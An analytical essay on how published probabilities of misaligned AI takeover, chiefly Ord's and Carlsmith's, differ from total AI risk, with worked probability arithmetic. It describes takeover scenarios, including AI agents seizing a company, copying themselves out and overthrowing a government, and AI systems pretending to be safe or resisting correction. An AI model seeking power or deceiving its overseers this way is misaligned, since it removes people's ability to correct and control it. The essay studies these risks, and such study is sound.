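# Estimates of misaligned AI takeover mistaken for total AI risk

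## What an estimate of AI risk has to specify

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Human extinction is the clearest example. A permanent collapse of civilisation or a dystopia that nobody could ever end would also count, because people would survive but lose the future they might have had. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites Ord's definition and sets out the argument that artificial intelligence could cause such a catastrophe.

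Several people have estimated the probability of misaligned AI takeover, and two of their estimates are cited especially often. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" within the next hundred years. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, and later raised this to over 10%. Other writers often quote both figures as the chance of catastrophe from AI of any kind, although they cover only misaligned AI.

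An estimate of AI risk depends partly on which outcome it covers. A plague that killed nine people in ten would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries. A world government that permanently denied people their freedom might be one, even if it kept ten billion people fed. Because existential catastrophe includes extinction as well as other outcomes, a person's probability of existential catastrophe must be at least as high as their probability of extinction, and it may be a good deal higher. Press accounts easily switch from one outcome to another. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that an online panic broke out in September 2026 when millions of people learned that leading researchers calculate the risk of "human extinction", but the odds in its next sentence, 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, are for "AI catastrophe".

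### Four routes to catastrophe

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. In a misaligned takeover, such systems gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises one version, which Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, described in November 2026. In his scenario, a swarm of AI agents working inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, then overthrow the US government. Hadshar splits the last step of the general argument into two claims: that humanity's loss of power would be permanent, and that permanent loss of power is an existential catastrophe. The second claim is not true by definition, so someone who thinks AI rulers might treat people well could consistently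 give takeover a higher probability than existential catastrophe.

Misuse is harm that people cause with an AI system that does what they want. For example, a cult that wants everyone dead but has no virologists could get the missing expertise from an AI model and release a virus that is both lethal and very contagious.

Power concentration occurs when a person or small group uses AI that obeys them to seize or entrench control. A president who refuses to leave office ordinarily needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may disobey. If AI systems did those jobs, the president would need almost no one, and if the systems also watched every citizen, the regime could outlast its founder indefinitely. This is a kind of misuse, but it is worth counting separately because an estimate of deaths from misuse would miss cases where nobody dies.

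Harm can also arise gradually from the structure of an economy or political system, without anyone intending it. Firms replace staff with AI because their competitors do. Governments come to get their revenue from AI companies and use AI to run their offices. Each step benefits whoever takes it, but eventually ordinary people have lost the wages, strikes and votes they used to make institutions serve them, and have no way to get them back.

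Others divide AI risk differently. Hadshar reports that the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit dealt with misuse and "loss of control". Misaligned power-seeking, Carlsmith's subject, is one class of loss of control, and Hadshar notes that some scholars add a route through the interaction of many AI systems. In an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, distinguished people misusing AI from AI "getting super smart and deciding it doesn't need us". He said that most of the risks, including all of the short-term ones, come from misuse, but that he talks mainly about the second kind.

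The effect of leaving some causes out of an estimate of AI risk depends on how much of the risk a person attributes to them. In AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence*, the AI researcher Jacob Hilton attributes around half of existential risk from AI to misalignment. On that view, treating an estimate of misalignment risk as the total would understate the risk by about half.

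### Degrees of belief

An insurer who gives a client a 1% chance of dying this year has counted deaths among similar clients. Nobody can do this for AI, because there is only one human history to observe and machines that outthink everyone have not existed yet. Probabilities of AI risk are instead degrees of belief, which express how strongly a person expects an event after considering the arguments. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability thinks it is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

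*‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% as "not grounded on science". According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*“AI教父”辛顿*, 2026), Hinton himself said on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that nobody really knows how to make a reasonable estimate, though he called 10% not unreasonable and thought it would be silly to say 1%. He later told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

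The bus comparison is slightly unfair, since bus companies have crash records. But Huang's objection is about how much weight a number deserves, and a reader still has to know what the number refers to. A person's degrees of belief also have to obey the rules of probability to be consistent, so the arithmetic of parts and totals applies even to guesses.

### The four parts of scope

The scope of an estimate is the set of causes and outcomes it covers, the period it applies to, and the conditions under which it holds. People who share figures for "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability of catastrophe from AI, usually leave most of this out.

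Hinton's range of 10% to 20% has been reported as the chance of two different outcomes. Constantin gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, while TechSpot reported it in 2025 as the chance that AI eventually takes control away from humans. Only TechSpot's wording covers a takeover that leaves people alive.

The period differs too, since "eventually" has no end date. For the same event and conditions, the probability over a longer period is at least as high as over a shorter one, and it can be much higher. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to just under 10% over a decade and about 40% over fifty years.

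Christiano's recent figures include more detail about their scope. Asked about the risk of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. In the same interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), he said the risk would be significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down much. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk near 50% over three years if the AI companies fail to take proactive steps.

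The same man gave estimates of about 10% and about 50% in the same month, but they don't conflict, because the second covers a period three times as long and adds a condition. A steady 10% a year would come to 27% over three years, so on that assumption the longer period explains less than half of the gap. The rest would have to come from the condition, or from a risk that rises as AI improves. These details are easy to lose. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with a 50% chance that "things end disastrously" if development proceeds as fast as it can. It includes the condition but omits the three-year period and replaces takeover with "disastrously".

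A footnote in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related complaint that a single p(doom) doesn't show what it assumes about efforts at prevention. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world mostly cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. If both were asked for the probability given a serious worldwide effort at prevention, their answers would be far apart.

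### Parts and totals

Total AI risk is the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by any route. A misalignment-only estimate covers only the routes that involve misaligned AI. The total includes those routes too, so it cannot be lower than the misalignment-only estimate.

A person's estimate for one part of AI risk should not exceed their estimate for the whole, provided both are made at the same time and use the same outcome, period and conditions. Estimates from different people can break this rule, as a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post for Carlsmith's report, shows. In 2017 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a "severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. That same year, the commenter had guessed that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at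 five organisations would give more than 10% to a narrower claim, that researchers would fail to solve some technical safety problem and the future would permanently lose much of its value as a result. The higher figure for the narrower claim is not a contradiction, because the two figures describe different people's beliefs and the narrower claim has no time limit. But a reader who took both as estimates of "AI risk" could not reconcile them.

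Estimates for separate categories of AI risk can't simply be added to get the total, because one catastrophe can belong to two categories. For example, a general might use AI to seize a country and then lose control of it to the same AI, which goes on to disempower everyone else. Simple addition would count this catastrophe twice, once as power concentration and once as misaligned takeover.

Take some invented numbers. One person gives 10% to catastrophe through misalignment, 5% through misuse and 3% through power concentration, with misuse here leaving out power grabs, and ignores gradual harm. The sum is 18%. Now suppose the three are independent, meaning that whether one happens has no bearing on whether the others do. The chance of avoiding all three is then the product of the chances of avoiding each:

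0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.829

The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.829, or about 17.1%. Adding the separate probabilities gives 18%, about 0.9 of a percentage point too high, because the sum includes the overlap more than once.

The 17.1% figure assumes that the three risks are independent. If no catastrophe can happen through more than one route, the total is 18%. If every catastrophe through misuse or power concentration also involves misaligned AI, the total is 10%. Without information about overlap, the three estimates show only that the total lies between the largest of them and their sum. A reckless race between AI companies would probably raise all three risks together, which would pull the total below 17.1%. But one existential catastrophe may leave little for a second to destroy, which would push the total back towards 18%. When the risks are this small, adding them gives nearly the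 same total as assuming independence, but the difference is large for risks of 50%, 40% and 30%. Independence then gives 79%, while the sum is 120%, which is too high to be a probability.

Mistaking one part of the risk for the total causes a much larger error than carelessly adding the parts. Someone who takes this person's 10% for total AI risk misses about 7 of the 17 percentage points, or two fifths of the risk the person believes in. Simply adding the parts would have given a figure off by less than one point.

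### Two senses of "all-things-considered"

An all-things-considered belief takes other people's opinions into account, whereas a person's own impression rests on the arguments alone. Hinton gave an estimate of each kind in a question-and-answer session in 2024. He personally thought the risk of "the existential threat" was more than 50%, but said he does not usually say so "because there are other people who think it's less". After taking into account the opinions of everybody he knows, he arrived at 10% to 20%.

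It is reasonable to adjust an estimate toward other people's views. If equally well-informed people have considered the same arguments and reached lower estimates, that is some evidence of a mistake. But unadjusted impressions are more useful for pooling many experts' opinions. Adjusted figures already include the other experts' views, so averaging them counts the same judgements several times.

Writers often quote Hinton's two figures separately. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the figure above 50%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) dates that remark to April 2024 and sets it beside a 10% chance of human extinction within 20 years, which Hinton thought was a reasonable estimate to give governments. It omits his explanation of why he holds two numbers. The quotations are accurate, but a reader who saw only one of them and then saw 10% to 20% in the news could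 easily conclude that Hinton had changed his mind.

People also use "all-things-considered" loosely, to mean that an estimate covers all causes. "Total AI risk" is a better name for that. Mixing up the two senses causes errors because the two corrections can move an estimate in opposite directions. Allowing for other people's views cut Hinton's figure by more than half, whereas adding causes can never lower an estimate. So if someone calls Ord's one in ten or Carlsmith's 5% all-things-considered because it allows for other people's views, readers still can't tell from that whether the figure includes misuse.

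## Ord's one in ten: what the text of The Precipice covers

Ord's one in ten comes from a table in *The Precipice* that lists his estimates for every kind of existential catastrophe he considers, over the hundred years after the book came out in 2020. Only one row mentions AI. Some of the others use the word "anthropogenic", which means caused by people.

| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
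|---|---|---|
| All natural risks together (asteroids, supervolcanoes and so on) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
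| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

The rows add up to 19%, which is closer to 1 in 5 than to Ord's 1 in 6. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one occurring is 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. So the rows account for his whole total and leave no obvious room for a danger without its own row, such as AI misuse.

In the caption, Ord warns that the estimates are very uncertain and that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For unaligned AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord explained that he had usually rounded to the nearest factor of 10. Rounding alone could then produce an error of about a factor of 3, because the halfway point between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 on a logarithmic scale is roughly 1 in 32. Michael Aird, who worked on existential risk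 with the research group Convergence Analysis, wrote in 2020 that a factor of 3 seemed surprisingly precise for this subject. He thought that even after a decade of research, a person might still be unsure of the order of magnitude.

### What the estimates assume

Ord explained his figures on the 80,000 Hours podcast the week the book came out, in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The figures already allow for what people will do about the dangers. If the world carried on mostly ignoring them, he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3, but he expected near misses and warning signs to prompt enough action to halve it. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun and probably removing one. The halving applies to all causes together, so it doesn't follow that he would have given 1 in 5 for AI if nobody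 responded to it.

Ord dates a catastrophe to when humanity loses its potential, which may be well before anyone dies. If an AI system took irreversible control in 2119, the catastrophe would fall within his hundred years even if its worst effects came later.

The one in ten is a probability of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction. Robert Wiblin, the podcast's host, introduced the table as a list of the chances of human extinction, but Ord said later in the conversation, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk." He thought an AI that went badly wrong might well keep people around, since they could be the most interesting thing it had access to. They would have no say in the future, so this would still be an existential catastrophe.

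### The "other threats"

Ord's discussion of unaligned AI mostly concerns a system that seizes control of the future from people. Later in the chapter, he says he focused on this scenario because "I find it the most plausible existential risk from AI". He then mentions other threats. One is that people gradually hand over power to AI systems and the future comes to serve inhuman values. Another is deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI. He notes "disagreement among experts about which one poses the greatest existential risk".

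The table doesn't show which of these the one in ten includes, and the word "unaligned" doesn't help much because, as far as Aird could tell, Ord never states exactly what he means by it. Ord does remark that the builders of an AI system may not be trying to align it with human values at all, and may have goals "such as winning wars or maximising profits". An AI that perfectly obeyed a dictator would be aligned with its owner, but it would still count as "unaligned" if the word means not aligned with humanity.

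Aird listed five kinds of catastrophe that the row might cover:

- An AI system isn't even trying to do what its operators want. It might plot to seize power, for example.
- The system is trying to do what they want, but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- The system does what its operators want, and the operators are malicious or hungry for power.
- The system follows the values that people believe they hold, but these turn out not to be what they truly value, or would value after reflection.
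- An AI system with no goals of its own upsets something else while doing its job, for example by making nuclear deterrence less stable.

The plotting system is a clear case of misaligned takeover, and the malicious operators are a clear case of misuse or power concentration. The others are harder to classify. An AI's catastrophic mistake could be called a failure of alignment, or incompetence in an aligned system.

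Aird saw three possible meanings of Ord's one in ten and didn't know which Ord meant. It could be the risk from all five kinds of catastrophe, the risk from some of them with the rest negligible, or the risk from some of them with the rest serious but not directly estimated.

### Does the figure include everything?

There is a decent case that Ord's table covers AI misuse. He set out to survey all existential risks, and he gave numbers even for those he thought extremely unlikely, such as a stellar explosion at one in a billion. It would be odd to leave out AI misuse, which he says some experts consider the greatest existential risk from AI. The table's rows also produce his total, so leaving misuse out of them would leave it out of the total.

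The way Ord arrived at his 10% estimate counts against reading it as total AI risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it could be seen as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future.

0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10

The 50% was in line with surveys of AI experts and of the public. In support of the 20%, Ord said that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and weren't that hopeful. This is a good reason to worry about misalignment, but it isn't evidence of how likely a government is to abuse an AI that obeys it.

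Ord also said he would be a lot less worried if advanced AI turned out not to be an agent that pursues goals, and if nobody could or would turn it into one. He had in mind a system that only answers questions. Such a system could still explain to a terrorist how to make a virus, so if misuse had been a large part of his 10%, the lack of agency should have reassured him less than it did.

Ord had made a similar distinction before the book appeared. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, an on-stage interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, he said that work on biological risk needs different skills because much of that risk comes from misuse. He described the danger from AI as the creation of systems that would, by default, control humanity's future. He put biological risk at perhaps a half or a quarter of AI risk, close to the book's figure of a third.

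These remarks make it unlikely that misuse contributes much to the one in ten, but they don't rule out a gradual loss of control. If people hand over power bit by bit until AI systems run everything, they have created something more intelligent than themselves and failed to stay in charge, which are the two steps Ord multiplied. It would be a stretch to include a world dictator with obedient AI. Most of humanity would have lost control of its future in that case too, but Ord explained the loss of control by comparing people to blackbirds and orangutans, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species.

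### Could the rest be negligible?

Aird doubted that Ord considered the AI catastrophes outside the one in ten too unlikely to include, since the table goes down to one in a billion and Ord presumably thought AI misuse was more likely than that. Ord's remark about disagreement among experts is another reason for doubt. He relied on expert opinion for his 50%, so he probably wouldn't have treated a danger as practically zero when some experts ranked it first.

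A weaker version is quite plausible. Suppose Ord thought in 2020 that AI takeover had a 10% chance and all other AI catastrophes together added 2 percentage points. If someone had asked him for the total risk from AI, he might still have said "about 1 in 10", because 12% rounds to 10%. He may then never have needed to decide whether the row included misuse.

But Ord didn't round all his estimates so coarsely. He distinguished 1 in 30 from 1 in 50, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. If he had thought misuse added 5 points to the AI figure, he could have written 1 in 7.

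### Could the rest be somewhere else?

Aird's remaining possibility is that the one in ten leaves out some serious AI risks for which Ord gave no direct estimate. This fits the phrase "other threats" well, as well as the calculation from loss of control. But it is hard to reconcile with Ord's total of 1 in 6, which he described to Wiblin and colleagues as his best guess at how likely humanity is to lose its potential this century. That total has to include catastrophes caused by AI misuse, whether or not they have a row, yet the rows already combine to slightly more than 1 in 6. The figures are too rough to prove anything, but they suggest that if Ord allowed for AI misuse outside the one in ten, he did so in other rows.

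Some AI misuse almost certainly belongs under engineered pandemics. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this row includes germ warfare by states, attacks by cults that want to kill everyone, and laboratory accidents. He said that the risk is so much higher than for natural pandemics because somebody may be trying to wipe out humanity. If a cult started a pandemic with instructions from an AI model, it would still be an engineered pandemic. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that language models could make it easier for people with bad intentions to create and release new pathogens, and he put this danger under pandemics. Moving this part of the risk to the AI row would mean subtracting it from the pandemic row, which would change how the two compare.

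A permanent dictatorship that relied on AI would fit best under "other anthropogenic risks". That row covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. Ord told MacAskill in 2018 that better surveillance technology, among other advances, might make lasting totalitarian rule possible. He gave the whole row 1 in 50, so AI-enabled dictatorship can account for at most 2 percentage points there.

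If AI made nuclear deterrence less stable and a war followed, the result would presumably fall under Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for risk from nuclear war. AI misuse doesn't fit well in the row for unforeseen risks, because Ord had already written about it.

Ord did include one danger in the total through other rows. According to the introduction to the 2020 interview, he estimated that wars between great powers effectively pose more than a percentage point of existential risk over the next century. Great-power war has no row of its own, and nuclear war accounts for only a tenth of a point. Most of the risk he attributed to such wars must therefore be in the other rows, where a war would make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by encouraging states to build worse bioweapons. AI misuse could also add to the total through other rows.

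Of Aird's three possibilities, this one has the most support, at least for misuse. The one in ten most likely covers losing control to AI systems, perhaps including gradual loss of control, while other rows cover catastrophes that people cause with obedient AI. But this is an inference from how Ord explained and classified his risks. He may instead have had takeover in mind and chosen a round number without considering which other AI catastrophes it included.

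### A lower and an upper limit

Ord's figures limit his total AI risk whichever meaning he intended. It can't be lower than his figure for unaligned AI or higher than his figure for all causes:

unaligned AI (10%) ≤ AI by any route ≤ all causes (16.7%)

So on Ord's 2020 figures, total AI risk was between 10% and about 17%. The lower figure assumes that the row covered every AI catastrophe. The total could reach 17% only if every other existential catastrophe, including asteroid impacts, also involved AI, so it must be somewhat lower than that.

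This leaves less room for the other routes than people might expect. Aird tentatively thought that the first four kinds of risk on his list all contribute substantially, and that none matters more than the other three combined. A system plotting to seize power would then account for at most half of the risk from those four. If that scenario alone had a 10% chance, the four together would come to at least 20%, ignoring overlap, which is more than Ord gave to all causes of existential catastrophe. Hilton's view that misalignment makes up around half of AI risk leads to the same conflict. Someone can consistently believe either split, but can't attribute to Ord the total that comes from combining it with a narrow reading of his one in ten.

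Mistaking the one in ten for Ord's total AI risk would understate his total by a factor of at most 1.67, which is less than the factor of 3 he warned about. He was relaxed about even larger differences, telling Wiblin and colleagues that 2% was "not all that different, really" from his own number and that it wouldn't take much evidence to move someone from one to the other. The ambiguity therefore hardly matters for a person deciding whether AI risk deserves attention.

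The distinction matters more when someone compares the one in ten with another estimate, such as a forecasting tournament's figure for AI extinction, or puts it in a list of p(doom)s. Leaving out a cause can only make an estimate of total AI risk too low, whereas Ord's uncertainty could move the right number in either direction. The limits of 10% and 17% also apply only to his central estimates. Someone who tripled the AI figure to 30%, as the caption allows, would have to raise the 17% total as well.

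### What Ord has said since

Ord has returned to the subject several times since 2020, but none of his statements settles whether the one in ten included misuse. In *The Precipice Revisited* he repeated it as his estimate for "Unaligned AI" and said the book had focused on the classic scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the danger of AI, in which an AI agent outmanoeuvres humanity. This confirms the chapter's main subject but doesn't show that the estimate covered only that scenario. He offered no new figures. He thought that none of the risks had changed very much and that the picture for AI was mixed, because language models were not inherently agents and had learned a great deal about human values, but the largest technology companies had begun to race each other.

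A year later, in a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin described the one in ten as the chance of humanity losing most of its potential future value "due to AI". Ord didn't correct him. This is only weak evidence for the broad meaning, because Wiblin was asking whether the number had gone up or down, and guests often let a loose paraphrase pass. Ord said he wasn't sure, and his reasons were again mostly about alignment. AI systems had learned to imitate human values and weren't agents by default, but companies seemed likely to cut corners to win the race.

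Ord was much more explicit about the different kinds of risk in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Within Reason*. "AI takeover is only one part of the risk," he said, and described three others. A political leader or the head of an AI company could use AI to seize power, perhaps with an army of loyal drones or a superintelligent system's advice. Terrorists could use it to make bioweapons. Or AI systems could earn their own income, outcompete people at work and gradually acquire most of the money and then most of the power. He said he didn't know which of the four posed the most risk.

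This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 table if takeover alone had a 10% chance. If one of the other scenarios were equally likely and independent of takeover, the chance of at least one of the two would be 19%, already above his 2020 total for all causes. With all four at 10% and independent, it would be 34%. Ord hasn't contradicted himself, because he can be unsure which risk is largest without thinking they are equal. But he can hardly have regarded the other three as negligible in 2025. Either the one in ten included more than takeover, or his views changed between 2020 and 2025.

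His views on timing have changed. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, Ord discussed AI systems that help to build their successors. He distinguished the danger that a misaligned system would pass on its aims from the danger that the leading company would gain too much power. Wiblin reports in a summary of the interview that Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. By this Ord means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of scientific progress.

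In 2020, Ord gave a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity would be developed within a hundred years. The two definitions aren't identical, but a median of 2038 implies a probability well above 50% by 2120. If it were 90%, for example, and the chance of losing control were still 20%, the product would be 18%, which is more than his 2020 total for all causes. Ord may well have lowered the 20%, since he regards the way language models learned about human values as a gift. He hasn't published a new figure for either probability, so the range of 10% to 17% reflects his views in 2020 and may be out of date.

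## Carlsmith's report: the claim behind 5% and "over 10%"

Unlike Ord, Joseph Carlsmith stated the scope of his estimate. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), he divided one argument for expecting a catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability. Near the start, he calls his subject "a very specific type of worry" and says there are lots of other ways to worry about AI, including other ways it could cause an existential catastrophe. The 5% is his probability that all six premises turn out true by 2070, a date he picked because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the answer.

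### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are advanced, able to plan and strategically aware. A system is advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo plans its moves in the board game Go but has no model of anything beyond the board, so it isn't an APS system. A language model that writes a business plan on request, without using the plan to pursue an objective, isn't one either.

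Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities up to that point.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
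| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith based the first probability on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by expert opinion and research at Open Philanthropy. For the second, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many of the jobs people want AI to do. His main reason for doubt was that collections of specialised programs might do those jobs just as well.

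Carlsmith found the third premise much harder to judge. A safe system doesn't need perfect objectives, because it only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and fifty years is a long time to work on the problem. A dangerous system also has to look good enough for somebody to use it. It might pretend to be safe, but Carlsmith thought this was a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking out for. Developers might still misjudge how well they could control a very profitable system, or release it despite their doubts because a competitor was about to release one.

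The trillion dollars in premise 4 is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. The first four premises together have a probability of about 14%, which others have since compared with forecasts of AI catastrophe. A trillion dollars in damage still falls far short of humanity losing control of the world, so he gave premise 5 only 40%. The remaining question, in premise 6, is whether a future run by AI systems would be bad, which he said he hadn't thought about very much.

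### Why misuse falls outside the argument

In premises 3 and 4, the AI systems seek power because of problems with their objectives. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned only if the designers didn't intend it and a problem with the system's objectives caused it. If an AI stock trader loses money because it wrongly expected a share price to rise, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because it had the right objective. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, rather than giving a bad presentation.

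Suppose a general tells an AI system to seize the capital, and it does. The system is seeking power, but only because the general wanted it to, so the coup doesn't satisfy premise 4, however much damage it does. Carlsmith acknowledges that designers may have bad intentions, but he treats this as part of the broader challenge of "making AI go well", much of which he puts outside the report.

Alignment in this sense has little to do with good behaviour, as one of his footnotes shows. Bob wants to make as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, who wants the same. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to maximise paperclips, even if his efforts kill Bob. By the same standard, an AI system that loyally helped its owner enslave everyone else would be aligned.

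Premise 5 requires nearly all of humanity to lose power permanently, which could easily describe a dictatorship where only the dictator and a few allies keep power. It excludes misuse only because it refers back to the power-seeking in premise 4, which has to be unintended.

Carlsmith gives a 52% chance that people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so. By his estimates, premise 3 is false in 60% of those cases, or 31% overall, because safe systems aren't much harder to build than dangerous ones. These cases add nothing to the 5%. But in many of them, powerful AI does what its owners want, which is what a would-be dictator needs. If these 31% of cases had, say, a 10% chance of ending in permanent dictatorship, that would add about 3 percentage points to total AI risk without changing Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

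The other 95% isn't the probability that AI turns out well. To check whether the framing had affected his numbers, Carlsmith restated the argument in positive terms and got about a 95% chance of avoiding "scenarios like the one discussed in the report". He glosses this as "we'll be fine", which is a little loose.

### Three probabilities

Carlsmith gives one figure for his six premises and suggests how to adjust it for a slightly broader claim. Total AI risk is broader still, and he doesn't estimate it.

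| Existential catastrophe by 2070 | Carlsmith's 2021 figure |
|---|---|
| Through all six premises | About 5% |
| Through misaligned, power-seeking AI of any kind | About 6% to 7% |
| From AI by any route | None |

Each row includes everything in the row above.

The second figure is higher because misaligned AI could take over even if one of the premises were false. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or accidentally release a system that didn't look attractive to use. A system too limited to count as an APS system might also seek power. Carlsmith says he would "probably" add a percentage point or two for cases like these. He calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled" and says that differences this small are in the noise.

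He allowed for a bigger gap in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post announcing the report. He wrote that he didn't think the cases outside his premises made up more than, for example, 50% of the risk from misaligned, power-seeking AI. At that limit, the second figure would be twice the first, or about 10%. If those cases added one or two percentage points, they would make up only 16% to 28% of the risk.

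Total AI risk also includes two kinds of cases that Carlsmith excludes in a footnote to this adjustment. These are AI that empowers "human actors in the wrong ways", such as dictators and terrorists, and misalignment that leads to catastrophe without any power-seeking. Because he excludes the second kind, even "risk from misaligned AI" is a slightly broader label than his estimate supports. He seems to have thought that kind unlikely. His example is an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends power to only one of two towns. This could do a lot of harm, but the system isn't seeking power for itself or trying to stop people from correcting it. Most of the risk his estimate leaves out is therefore probably harm that people cause with AI, along with gradual harm that nobody intends.

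Ord estimated the total risk from all causes, which set an upper limit on his estimate of the risk from AI. Carlsmith's report gives no such total, so the 6% to 7% is only a lower limit on what his estimate of total AI risk would be.

Carlsmith does hint at how he sees the rest of AI risk. The researcher Andrew Critch had argued that the field should concentrate on what happens when many people and many AI systems interact. Carlsmith disagreed, and said he would feel "substantially better about the situation" if people could reliably align AI with its designers' intentions. This suggests he didn't think most of the danger came from obedient AI. But he could have said the same whether he thought misalignment made up half of total AI risk or nine tenths of it.

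### How firm the 5% is

When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for all six premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day.

A range this wide is hard to avoid when multiplying six uncertain probabilities. If each premise had a probability of 86%, the product would be about 40%. At 32% each, it would be about 0.1%, almost 400 times smaller. Neither probability is unreasonable for a claim about AI decades from now.

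Changing a single premise can also matter a good deal. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a reviewer gives premise 1 a probability of 30%. Combined with Carlsmith's other five probabilities, that would give 2.4%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used his own probabilities for all six premises and got 3% to 4%. In the Alignment Newsletter (2021), he correctly limits this estimate to the risk from the argument in Carlsmith's report.

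Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the number was much too low. He wrote in the forum comments that 5% meant being 95% confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". He suspected that the method was lowering the estimate. People are reluctant to give any one step a very high probability, so the more steps they list, the less likely the conclusion looks. They may also judge each step without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

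Carlsmith had raised the same worry in the report and tried the argument again with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was 4.6%, close to the original. This was a weak test, as he admitted, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. He also pointed out that a forecast with fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. Paul Christiano made a similar point in the comments. He wrote that most events as specific as people building an AI that permanently outmanoeuvres humanity don't happen, so 5% and 95% are not equally bold predictions. But he agreed that multiplying the probabilities of steps goes wrong when the steps share a cause that the forecaster doesn't notice.

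This dispute is about the probability of misaligned takeover. If Bensinger is right, 5% is too low even for takeover alone, and adding the risk from misuse wouldn't correct that estimate.

### The rise to over 10%

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had gone up since April 2021 and was now ">10%". Versions of the note appear in the abstract, the introduction and the section on probabilities. He gave no reason for the increase in any of them, and he did not change the probabilities of the six premises.

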